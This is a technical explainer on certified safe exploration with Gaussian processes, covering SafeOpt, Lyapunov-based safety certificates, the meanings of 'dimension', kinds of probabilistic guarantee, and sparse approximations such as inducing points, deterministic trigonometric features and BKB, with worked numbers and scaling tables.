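# Scaling certified safe exploration beyond low-dimensional systems

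## What a safety certificate consists of, and what "dimension" means

Certified safe exploration methods let a program improve a physical system by trial and error, as long as each trial has a safety certificate. The certificate is a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions and with at least a stated probability, the trial will not cross a stated limit. The methods draw on Bayesian optimization, a machine learning technique for finding good settings of an expensive process in as few experiments as possible, and on control theory, which has tools for proving that a machine will settle into a steady state. They work well when a handful of numbers describe the problem. Larger problems are much harder, for reasons that depend partly on which quantity "dimension" refers to.

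### Two gains on a quadrotor

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, and most controllers contain a few constants that somebody has to set. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned two such constants, called gains, on a small four-rotor drone. The controller set the desired pitch angle to k₁ times the position error plus k₂ times the velocity. Some pairs of gains make the drone fly smoothly to its target, while others make it unstable, and it crashes.

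The drone also ran a proprietary onboard controller that the team had no model of, so they could not compute the best pair and had to test pairs in flight. In each trial the drone moved one metre, and the team scored its flight over the next five seconds. A pair counted as safe if its score did not fall significantly below that of a poor but stable starting pair. The 10,000 candidate pairs included some that were certain to cause a crash. The method tested 30 pairs, and none scored below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with the pair whose score was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

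Tuning of this kind is now common. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies on real hardware. The formulation treats the machine as a black box. An unknown function f assigns a score f(x) to each setting x, and an experiment returns that score plus noise. A setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h for some threshold h. Safe optimization requires every setting tried during the search to be safe, while constrained optimization requires only that the final answer respect the limit.

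### Predicting settings nobody has tried

Certifying an untried setting requires a prediction of its score and a limit on how wrong that prediction can be. A Gaussian process (GP) models an unknown function and returns a prediction and a standard deviation at every input. The standard deviation provides part of the error limit. A GP treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. Values at nearby inputs usually have a high covariance, so a measurement at one input helps predict the value at the other.

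After n trials, and with a prior prediction of zero everywhere, the GP's mean and variance at a new setting x are

$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} y_n$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} k_n(x)$$

Here y_n is the vector of measured scores, K_n is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, k_n(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tried setting, and λ is the noise variance.

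A small example shows how this leads to a certificate. Suppose one trial gave a measured score of 2, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the safety threshold is 0. At a setting whose correlation with the tried one is 0.9, the formulas give a prediction of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Two standard deviations below the prediction is 0.89, which is above the threshold. At a setting with a correlation of 0.5, the prediction is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the lower bound is −0.74. Only the first setting is certified safe, although both predictions are above the threshold.

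How far safety extends from a trial therefore depends on how fast the kernel decays. The quadrotor study used a Matérn kernel, in which the correlation between two settings is (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r), where r is their distance divided by a "length scale". In the toy calculation, certification stops when the correlation falls to about 0.71, which happens at a distance of roughly 0.6 length scales. The team set the length scale to 0.05 for gains that ranged over an interval 0.7 wide, so one good flight certifies only a small region around the gains it tested.

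The variance formula depends on the locations of the trials but not on the measured scores y_n. If the chosen kernel is too smooth for the real function, surprising measurements will change the prediction without widening the error bars, so the choice of kernel needs a justification from outside the data.

That something is usually an assumption about the function's complexity. Each kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, ·), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The standard assumption is that f lies in this space and that its norm is at most a known number B. It has a concrete consequence. For a kernel with prior variance 1,

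$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B\sqrt{2 - 2k(x,x')}$$

so a function with norm at most B can change by no more than 0.45B between two settings with correlation 0.9. A cliff between two neighbouring settings needs an enormous norm, and the bound B rules it out.

With B in hand, one can turn the standard deviation into a confidence interval, μ(x) ± βσ(x). The product βσ is the confidence width. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the multiplier that analyses of these methods most often use, a result of Chowdhury and Gopalan:

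$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$$

R limits the size of the noise, δ is the failure probability that the user accepts, and γ is the information gain, the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about f. γ makes β grow during a run, faster in some problems than in others. Under these assumptions and a technical condition on λ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true function stays inside the interval at every input and in every round. Here f is fixed, and the randomness comes from the measurement noise.

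### One round of SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which much of the later work builds. To start, SafeOpt needs a safe seed, which is at least one setting the user already knows to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance.

1. For every setting, compute the confidence interval and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so that it can only shrink. Call its ends ℓ(x) and u(x).
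2. Enlarge the safe set. A setting x′ joins if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance. If the lower bound at x is 0.9 above the threshold and L is 10, everything within 0.09 of x joins.
3. Within the safe set, mark the potential maximizers, whose upper bound reaches at least the best lower bound, and the potential expanders, which would certify at least one new setting if their score turned out as high as u(x).
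4. Try the marked setting with the widest interval, record the score and update the GP.

On the quadrotor, the first few flights used gains close to the starting ones. Later flights tested more widely spaced gains to expand the safe set, and the last flights searched the best region more finely.

That experiment used a modified second step. Because good values of L are hard to find, the team certified a setting directly whenever its own lower confidence bound cleared the threshold, and relied on the kernel to encode the smoothness assumption. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, proved that this kernel-based version remains safe under the same RKHS assumption. They also extended the method to several safety limits at once. However, they could no longer easily prove that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach.

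Sui and colleagues proved both halves together for the original version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run is safe, and after finitely many rounds the algorithm finds a setting within ε of the best one that is safely reachable. If a better setting lies beyond an unsafe gap, the algorithm will never try it, and no other algorithm limited to the same information could certify it either. Their tests used synthetic functions with two inputs and spinal-cord stimulation data with four inputs. A third test, on film recommendations, used 20 features per film, but with a linear kernel, which is a far stronger assumption than smoothness.

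### Safety that has to last

SafeOpt assigns one score to a whole experiment. Many systems need a finer kind of certificate, because what the machine does now determines where it will be in a second. For example, the state of a pendulum that a motor holds upright consists of its angle and angular velocity. The motor's torque is limited, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum will fall whatever the motor does. Even well within the permitted angle, the pendulum can already be swinging outward too fast for the motor to stop it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that satisfying the constraints at one instant does not imply safety. Safety requires a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

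The usual way to find such a set is with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function v of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For mechanical systems, kinetic plus potential energy is a natural candidate for v. Suppose that, under a given policy (the control rule), v decreases at every step from every state where 0 < v ≤ c. Then a pendulum that starts in the set of states with v ≤ c cannot leave it, since leaving would require v to rise above c, and if the dynamics are reasonably smooth, the pendulum returns to the upright position. This set is called a region of attraction, meaning that the controlled system returns to its target from any state in it.

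*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines this idea with Gaussian processes. Its GP predicts the next state from the current state and action, rather than predicting a score. If μ is the predicted next state, then v at the true next state is at most v(μ) + L_v βσ, where L_v limits how fast v can change. When that upper limit is below the current value of v throughout the set, the decrease holds despite the uncertainty. Checking this condition throughout the set is a separate computational problem. The safe seed is an initial policy that stabilizes the system near the target, perhaps only in a small region.

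In a test on a simulated pendulum, the method started from a model with too small a mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction.

### Three numbers that all go by the name of dimension

A claim that some method "scales to 50 dimensions" can refer to any of three quantities.

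"Dimension" can mean the number of tuned parameters, which was two for the quadrotor. The user can partly choose this number. For example, Stenger and colleagues use a cart-pole (a pendulum on a moving cart) whose controller has four gains, and they tune only one for illustration.

"Dimension" can also mean the number of state and action coordinates. The quadrotor model had four states (position, velocity, pitch and angular velocity) and one input. SafeOpt doesn't use these coordinates, so the hidden states of the onboard controller caused no problem. But its certificate covers only the task that the score measures, here a one-metre move from rest. A Lyapunov certificate covers every starting state in a region, but it requires the GP to model the dynamics over all states and actions.

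| Task | Tuned parameters | State + action coordinates | Inputs to the GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor gains | 2 | 4 + 1 | 2 |
| Spinal-cord stimulation | 4 | not modelled | 4 |
| Simulated pendulum | over 1,000 | 2 + 1 | 3 |

A single number for dimension can be misleading, as the pendulum row shows. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, so it had more than a thousand weights. The certification problem is still low-dimensional, because the GP has three inputs and the decrease condition ranges over two state coordinates.

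The remaining quantity, effective dimension, is a property of the function itself. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the smallest dimension of a linear subspace such that moving at right angles to the subspace never changes the function's value. The paper illustrates this with a function of two inputs that varies along only one. The direction need not line up with an axis. A function of x₁ + x₂ alone has effective dimension one, although both inputs matter. A problem with a billion nominal inputs can therefore be easy if its effective dimension is low, as with the billion dimensions in the paper's title.

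A real machine will rarely meet the requirement of exact constancy. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (2026) uses a relaxed version, the ε-effective dimension, and tests for it in MSLR, a real dataset for ranking search results. A small leftover variation slightly reduces performance in ordinary optimization, but it is more serious for a certificate because the ignored directions could carry a setting across the safety threshold.

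### What the guarantee promises

"Safe with probability 0.99" is ambiguous until one says what the 0.99 applies to.

Under a joint guarantee, every step of a run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. SafeOpt's theorem has this form, since every trial is safe if all the confidence intervals hold. A per-step guarantee is weaker because it bounds the chance of failure at each step separately, and failures can add up over a run. If each step is independently safe with probability 0.99, a run of 500 steps has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, of having no violations, and the expected number of violations is five.

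Independence is an assumption. If the same modelling error causes all the failures, they may cluster in a few runs and leave most runs without any. The per-step figure alone therefore allows the probability that the whole run is safe to be anywhere between 0 and 0.99. The only general way to get a guarantee for the whole run is to add the per-step failure probabilities, so promising 99 percent over 500 steps requires each step to fail with probability at most 0.00002.

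An expected-cost guarantee is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes it as a limit on the expected sum of safety costs over an episode. Single episodes may exceed the limit as long as the average does not. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit of 1 allows one violation in every episode, or a hundred violations in one episode out of a hundred. The limit also applies to a given policy, so the final policy can meet it even if training was unsafe.

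Expected costs and joint probabilities are nevertheless related because, as Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the expected number of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound over T + 1 time steps. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, so the total cost is the number of violations minus δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ. A small error remains if later costs are given less weight, as they usually are in reinforcement learning. A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of violations. For example, a policy that becomes unsafe in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays unsafe for a hundred steps, has a joint failure probability of 0.01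 but an expected count of 1.

All three kinds of guarantee are conditional, and their value depends largely on how believable the condition is. The pendulum theorem requires a calibrated model, one whose confidence intervals contain the truth at least as often as their stated probability. For a GP, calibration follows from the RKHS assumption, the right kernel and a valid B. For most other models, calibration has to be assumed. Even with a GP, B is very hard to derive from what engineers know about a machine. Engineers also cannot safely fit the kernel's settings to the data during the run, because the resulting intervals may fail to contain the true function. The 2016 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues fixes the settings beforehand for this reason.

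In practice, the β from the formula is often so large that the safe set never grows, so the quadrotor and pendulum experiments both fixed it at 2. The papers acknowledge that this replaces the theorems' guarantee with roughly a per-trial one for the quadrotor and a per-state one for the pendulum. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no SafeOpt implementation that had set β without such a heuristic. To test it, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 and the correct kernel. 2,862 of the runs tried an unsafe setting, even though the function had a single input, so high dimension did not cause these failures.

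The remaining kind of evidence is a purely empirical record, such as the quadrotor's 30 flights without a failure when β is a heuristic. Even if the flights had been independent and equally risky, 30 successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent per flight. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 flights without a failure.

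## The computing cost of Gaussian processes, and approximations that keep a guarantee

The quadrotor's 30 flights gave its GP a 30-by-30 matrix, which any laptop can process in well under a millisecond. A GP that models a machine's dynamics has far more data, because every time step yields a measurement. At 20 steps per second, 10,000 measurements accumulate in just over eight minutes. The exact formulas are slow at that size, and most standard ways to speed them up change the standard deviation on which the certificate depends.

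### Where the cubic cost comes from

The formulas for the mean and the variance both contain the inverse of K_n + λI. In practice, a program factorizes this matrix into a triangular matrix times its transpose (a Cholesky factorization), which takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. With this factor, each prediction takes about n operations for the mean and n² for the standard deviation. Adding a measurement also takes about n² operations, since the program can extend the old factor by one row, but any change to the kernel's settings requires a new factorization.

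| Measurements n | Operations to factorize | Time at 100 billion operations per second | Memory for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 3 milliseconds | 8 MB |
| 10,000 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 3 seconds | 800 MB |
| 100,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 56 minutes | 80 GB |

SafeOpt also computes a standard deviation at every candidate setting. With 10,000 measurements and the quadrotor's 10,000 candidates, this takes about 10¹² operations, or ten seconds, per round unless the program reuses work from the previous round.

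The number of inputs d directly affects only the calculation of distances between points. Filling the matrix therefore takes about n²d operations, and for a given n the factorization doesn't depend on d. Higher dimensions require more computation mainly because a larger space takes more data to cover, which increases n. A grid with five points per axis has 125 points in three dimensions and about 9.8 million in ten. The matrix for the ten-dimensional grid would occupy 763 terabytes, and factorizing it at the speed in the table would take 98 years.

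Scattered data show the same growth as a grid. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, bound the variance at a point by counting the measurements within some radius of it. For n randomly placed measurements in d dimensions, the count keeps growing only if the radius shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d). Halving the radius therefore takes about 8 times as much data in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten. However, the data need not fill the neighbourhood, because dense measurements along a single line through the point also reduce the variance there to zero.

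### Inducing points, and how they can certify everything

The most popular approximation summarizes the n measurements by the function's values at m chosen inputs, called inducing points, where m is much smaller than n.

1. Choose the m inducing points, often from among the inputs already tried.
2. Use all n measurements to infer the function's values at those points, with an uncertainty for each. This costs about nm² operations.
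3. Predict everywhere else by interpolating from those m values.

With 100,000 measurements and 500 inducing points, the computing time falls from the 56 minutes in the table to about a quarter of a second. Michalis Titsias gave the method its standard form in 2009 by choosing the distribution over the m values that lies closest to the exact posterior. In 2013 James Hensman, Nicolò Fusi and Neil Lawrence showed how to train it on small batches of data, so that the time for one training step no longer depends on n.

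The variance, as given by Vakili, Scarlett and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Sparse Approximation Methods in Kernel-Based Learning*, is

$$\bar\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_m(x)^\top K_{mm}^{-1}k_m(x) + k_m(x)^\top\left(K_{mm}+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_{mn}K_{nm}\right)^{-1}k_m(x)$$

where K_mm holds the kernel values among the inducing points, K_mn those between inducing points and measurements, and k_m(x) those between the inducing points and x. The first two terms give the uncertainty that would remain if the values at the inducing points were known exactly. The last term adds the uncertainty about those values. Far from every inducing point k_m(x) goes to zero, and the variance returns to the prior variance k(x,x), as it should.

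An older version, the subset of regressors, replaces k(x,x) with the approximate kernel k_m(x)ᵀK_mm⁻¹k_m(x). The first two terms then cancel, and the variance falls to zero far from the inducing points, a problem known as variance starvation.

The one-trial example from the previous section shows the effect on a certificate. The measured score was 2, the prior variance 1, the noise variance 0.01 and the threshold 0. Suppose the tried setting is the only inducing point, and consider a setting whose correlation with it is 0.1. Both versions predict a score of 0.20 there. The correct standard deviation is 0.995, so the lower bound at two standard deviations is −1.79 and the setting is not certified. The understated standard deviation is 0.01, so the lower bound is 0.18 and the setting is certified. For any positive correlation c, the lower bound with the understated standard deviation is 1.78c,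 which is above the threshold. The kernels in common use have a positive correlation at every distance, so one good trial would certify the entire space.

Both versions give the same prediction, so the choice between them wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted that. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would suffer somewhat more, because it would neglect unexplored regions and might settle for a mediocre setting. Safe exploration uses the lower bound to decide which settings the machine may run.

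Robots already run sparse GPs in their safety systems, mainly for speed. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Adaptive Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes in High-Order Uncertain Models*, built a filter that corrects unsafe commands to a seven-joint arm. By replacing inducing points one at a time, they cut the model update time in simulation from 0.036 seconds to 0.006 seconds. Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2025), in *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation*, steered a real quadrotor around a chair using a sparse GP of the chair's surface. Their safety function adds the variance to the prediction, and positive values mean free space. Missing data raise the variance and so make a place count as safer, whereas in a certificate more uncertainty makes a place count as less safe.

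### Subsets, local experts and random features

The simplest way to save computing time is to discard data. Keeping every tenth measurement reduces the computation for factorizing a thousandfold, and the result is still an exact GP. Its variance is larger at every input, so discarding data errs toward caution. The usual confidence bound still applies as long as the rule for discarding does not depend on the measured scores. The bound would fail if an engineer dropped the worst scores as outliers.

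Local experts keep all the data but divide them among many small GPs, each fitted to a region or a batch. One common way to combine their predictions is to multiply their distributions, which adds their precisions (the inverse variances) and can understate the uncertainty. Far from all data, each of 100 experts correctly gives the prior variance of 1, but the combined variance is 0.01. Using only the nearest expert's prediction avoids this, but then the model changes from region to region, and a bound for one expert does not cover the next. A certificate for the whole space has to divide the allowed failure probability among all the experts.

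Random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht introduced in 2007, apply to kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. Such a kernel is an average of cosine waves over a distribution of frequencies. The method draws Q frequencies from that distribution, turns each into a sine and a cosine, and fits a weighted sum of these 2Q waves to the data. The amount of computation now depends on the number of waves, and the measurements enter only through sums that are quick to update.

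But 2Q weights can describe only a limited family of functions. As measurements accumulate, the weights become more certain, and the standard deviation can become small everywhere, even in regions with no data. Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching*, note that avoiding this would take an infeasibly large number of random features. They add that a later variant with deterministic frequencies has a reliable error bound, but the number of features it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

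### A Fourier model that accounts for what it leaves out

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a finite set of waves, but it bounds the error from the missing ones and adds that bound to the confidence interval. The model, called a DTF-GP, is meant for model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The unknown function g is the gap between a physical model of the machine and the machine's real behaviour, and its input z combines the state and the action.

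The construction fixes everything before the run starts.

1. For each input j, choose a period T_j somewhat longer than the input's range.
2. Form the grid of frequencies ω_q = (q₁/T₁, …, q_d/T_d), where the q_j are integers. Since q and −q describe the same wave, keep one of each pair.
3. Give each frequency the weight λ_q = C exp(−ω_qᵀDω_q). This copies the squared-exponential kernel, in which the correlation at r length scales is exp(−r²/2). C plays the part of the prior variance, and the diagonal matrix D that of the squared length scales.
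4. Keep the Q nonzero frequencies with ω_qᵀDω_q ≤ r², which are the ones with the largest weights. They fill an ellipsoid.

Each input z then becomes a list of M = 2Q + 1 features:

$$\phi(z) = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_0},\ \sqrt{2\lambda_1}\cos(2\pi\omega_1^\top z),\ \sqrt{2\lambda_1}\sin(2\pi\omega_1^\top z),\ \ldots,\ \sqrt{2\lambda_Q}\sin(2\pi\omega_Q^\top z)\right)$$

If Φ_N stacks the features of the N measured inputs and σ_n² is the noise variance, the mean and variance are

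$$\mu_N(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\,\phi(z)^\top W^{-1}\Phi_N^\top y, \qquad \sigma_N^2(z) = \phi(z)^\top W^{-1}\phi(z), \qquad W = I + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\Phi_N^\top\Phi_N$$

W is an M × M matrix regardless of the number of measurements. Adding one measurement takes about M² operations, compared with N² for the exact GP.

On its own, this variance would starve like that of any other finite model. The paper's Theorem 2 prevents that. Let Pg be the part of g that the retained waves can represent, and suppose that g has RKHS norm at most B and the noise is limited by R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every input z and every number of measurements N,

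$$|g(z)-\mu_N(z)| \le |g(z)-Pg(z)| + \beta_N\,\sigma_N(z)$$

$$\beta_N = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{\ln\det W + 2\ln(1/\delta)} + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\sqrt{e^\top\Phi_N W^{-1}\Phi_N^\top e}$$

The vector e holds the differences g − Pg at the N measured inputs. The exact GP's bound is otherwise the same, but it lacks |g(z) − Pg(z)| and the term in e, and its determinant uses the kernel matrix instead of Φ_NᵀΦ_N. More data cannot reduce the first extra term, |g(z) − Pg(z)|. The second, at the end of β_N, accounts for how the missing waves distort the fit.

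Neither term can be computed directly, because g is unknown. But for the weights above, the paper shows that the error |g(z) − Pg(z)| is at most 2B times the square root of the total discarded weight, and it bounds that weight by a one-dimensional integral. If ε is the resulting bound on the error, the last term of β_N is at most √N ε/σ_n. This bound grows with the number of data points N, so a longer run needs a smaller ε and therefore more frequencies.

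Jagdt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with two state coordinates and one control input, so the GP had three inputs. The physical model was a linear approximation with a mass of 0.149 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. They set ε to a hundredth of the noise level, which determined the number of features. The last term of β_N was therefore at most 0.2 with 400 measurements and could reach 1 with 10,000, compared with a B of 20.

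Over 50 runs, the DTF-GP and the exact GP gathered similar amounts of information, and both kept the pendulum within its limits. The DTF-GP's time per planning step barely depended on the number of initial measurements, while the exact GP slowed down as that number increased. With few measurements, the exact GP was faster. The DTF-GP's run time also varied more, because its number of frequencies depends on the length scales fitted in each run.

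The safety guarantee is that all states and actions jointly stay within their limits at all times with probability at least 1 − n_xδ, where n_x is the number of state coordinates. With δ = 0.05 and two coordinates, that probability is at least 90 percent. The guarantee requires a backup controller that can hold the pendulum in a known safe region, and every plan has to end in that region.

Two conditions weaken the guarantee in practice. The team estimated B from noise-free samples of the true model error, which are available only in simulation. The theorem also covers only functions that repeat with period T_j. For other functions, the paper bounds the additional error by an expression that shrinks like exp(−(T − L)²/(2ℓ²)), where L is the input's range and ℓ the length scale, but the confidence interval does not include this error. With T = 1.2L, as in the pendulum test, the exponential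 factor is 0.0003 if ℓ is L/20 but 0.61 if ℓ is L/5. A smoother function has a larger ℓ and so needs a longer period, which requires a finer grid with more frequencies.

### Earlier bounds for sparse models

Before Jagdt and colleagues published their paper, at least two scalable GP methods came with an error bound that holds at all inputs at once. They cite neither, and write that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier scalable GP method had such a bound.

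The older one is BKB (budgeted kernelized bandit), by Calandriello and colleagues. After each trial, it keeps each past input as an inducing point with a probability proportional to that input's current variance. Inputs that the rest of the data already explain tend to drop out. BKB's variance formula matches the inducing-point formula above up to a constant factor, so the variance does not vanish far from the data. The paper proves that, with high probability, this variance stays within a factor α of the exact variance at every input and in every round. The user picks α, and a value of 3 keeps the standard deviation within a factor of 1.73.

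The proof of BKB's performance contains the bound that a certificate needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unknown function lies in an ellipsoid in function space around the sparse prediction in every round, so |f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ β̃σ̃(x) for all x simultaneously. The bound holds for any bounded kernel, even when trials depend on earlier scores, as they do in SafeOpt. For α = 3, the term B in the multiplier becomes 2.41B, and the noise term gains a logarithmic factor. BKB uses only the upper ends of the intervals, because it looks for the best option and ignores safety, but the lower ends are equally valid. *Ada-BKB* (2021) extends the algorithm to continuous spaces, where listing every candidate is impossible.

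Vakili and colleagues prove a second uniform bound. At a single input, their multiplier is

$$\beta = \left(2+\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda}\right)B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the exact kernel matrix and its sparse approximation. A good choice of inducing points keeps λ_max below λ, and the first term is then at most 3B. Extending the bound to a continuous space adds a margin of about 2β/√n, with a somewhat larger β.

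This result requires the inputs and the inducing points to be chosen independently of the measurement noise. SafeOpt violates this condition in its second round, when it uses the first score to choose a trial. Vakili and colleagues avoid the problem in their own algorithm by choosing trials in batches. Within a batch, the algorithm selects trials by their variance, which does not depend on the scores, and at the end it computes the intervals from that batch alone. A safe version could do the same by keeping the safe set fixed during each batch, but its intervals would not use data from earlier batches.

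The claim to be first is therefore too broad, and BKB's bound in particular would suit safe exploration. The DTF-GP still has practical advantages. It doesn't rely on a random draw of inducing points, which could fail, and its features stay fixed during a run. Of the three papers, only the DTF-GP paper uses its bound in a controller.

### How the approximations grow with dimension

The pendulum had three inputs, and the amount of computation the method needs depends heavily on the number of inputs, d. Each retained frequency corresponds to a pair of integer vectors q and −q inside a d-dimensional ellipsoid. M therefore equals the number of integer vectors in the ellipsoid, which is roughly its volume. Halving all the length scales doubles the ellipsoid's width in every direction and multiplies M by about 2^d.

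For example, with a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of a quarter of the period in every direction, the weights are proportional to exp(−1.23|q|²). Keeping just enough frequencies to hold the discarded weight to one part in 10,000 limits the projection error to 2 percent of B. Counting integer vectors gives the following numbers.

| Inputs d | Largest retained \|q\|² | Frequencies Q | Features M | Memory for W |
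|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 200 bytes |
| 3 | 9 | 61 | 123 | 0.12 MB |
| 5 | 10 | 951 | 1,903 | 29 MB |
| 10 | 14 | 821,054 | 1,642,109 | 21.6 TB |

The cut-off has to rise with dimension because more of the weight lies in the outer shells. With three or five inputs, the method needs little computation. With ten, it would be slower than the exact GP until the data set exceeded about 1.6 million measurements. The pendulum's error target was also much stricter than 2 percent of B, and a stricter target adds frequencies in every row. An input that barely changes the function may add no frequencies, because the ellipsoid can be too thin in that direction to contain any nonzero ones.

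The number of inducing points grows more slowly, at least in theory. For Matérn kernels, the method of Vakili and colleagues needs about n^(d/(2ν+d)) of them, where n is the number of measurements, d is the number of inputs, and ν measures the kernel's smoothness. For the quadrotor's kernel (ν = 3/2) and 10,000 measurements, that is about 40 inducing points with two inputs and 1,200 with ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

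The constants are large, though. The sampling rule they rely on can use up to 384 s ln(3s/δ) inducing points. Here s is the model's number of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent features of the function that the data can resolve. The papers call s an "effective dimension", but it is unrelated to the number of input directions that matter. With s = 100 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 396,000 points, far more than the 10,000 measurements. The theorem therefore guarantees no saving in this case, although far fewer points may be enough in practice.

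BKB draws its inducing points from inputs already tried, which suits safe exploration because their number depends on the region explored so far, whereas the DTF-GP's frequencies have to cover the whole box from the start. A learner confined to a small safe set can therefore use few inducing points even when the space has many dimensions. In the worst case, BKB keeps every input and becomes the exact GP. This happens when the data resolve many independent features of the function, which also raises the information gain and so widens the confidence intervals.

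## How confidence widths grow with dimension

In the confidence interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), β depends on the information gain γ. When the input has many dimensions, γ can grow so fast that the usual error bounds stop shrinking as data arrive. A faster approximation of the GP does not narrow the interval.

### Information gain as a determinant

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, brought information gain into the analysis of these algorithms. It is the mutual information between the measured scores and the unknown function, or how far the scores reduce the uncertainty about f. For a GP with noise variance λ and measurements at x₁, …, xₙ, it equals

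$$I_n = \tfrac12\ln\det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_n\right) = \tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{\lambda}\right)$$

and γₙ is the largest value of Iₙ over all possible choices of n inputs. The sum on the right gives the determinant a plain meaning. Each trial contributes according to how uncertain the model was about its outcome just beforehand, compared with the noise. A measurement that the GP could already predict adds little.

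Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and a learner runs 100 trials at settings so far apart that their scores are uncorrelated. The last column gives the part of β that depends on γ, for a failure probability δ of 0.01.

| Distinct settings among the 100 trials | Information gain | √(2(Iₙ + 1 + ln 100)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 35 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 231 | 21.7 |

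The number of inputs determines how many nearly uncorrelated settings fit into the search space. If three fit along each axis, 9 fit with two inputs, 243 with five and 3.5 billion with twenty.

### Where the multiplier comes from

When the GP's noise variance λ equals R², the square of the noise limit, Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier takes its unit-noise form:

$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

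The prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measured scores, with weights z(x) = (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹kₙ(x). Each score is a true value plus noise, so part of the prediction error comes from the noise and the rest would exist without it.

1. *The error without noise.* Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, show that σ²(x) is the largest squared error that noise-free data would allow for any function of norm 1, plus λ‖z(x)‖². For a function of norm at most B, this part of the error is therefore at most Bσ(x).
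2. *The noise, if the trial locations do not depend on it.* The same identity limits ‖z(x)‖ to σ(x)/√λ. The weighted noise then has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ(x), so it exceeds √(2 ln(1/δ)) σ(x) with probability at most δ.
3. *The noise, if the locations depend on it.* In safe exploration, each score influences where the next trial takes place, so the weights depend on the noise and step 2 fails. The proof instead bounds the noise in all directions of the function space at once. Its effect at any x is at most σ(x) times a single random number, and with probability at least 1 − δ that number stays below √(2γₙ + 2 ln(1/δ)) in every round.

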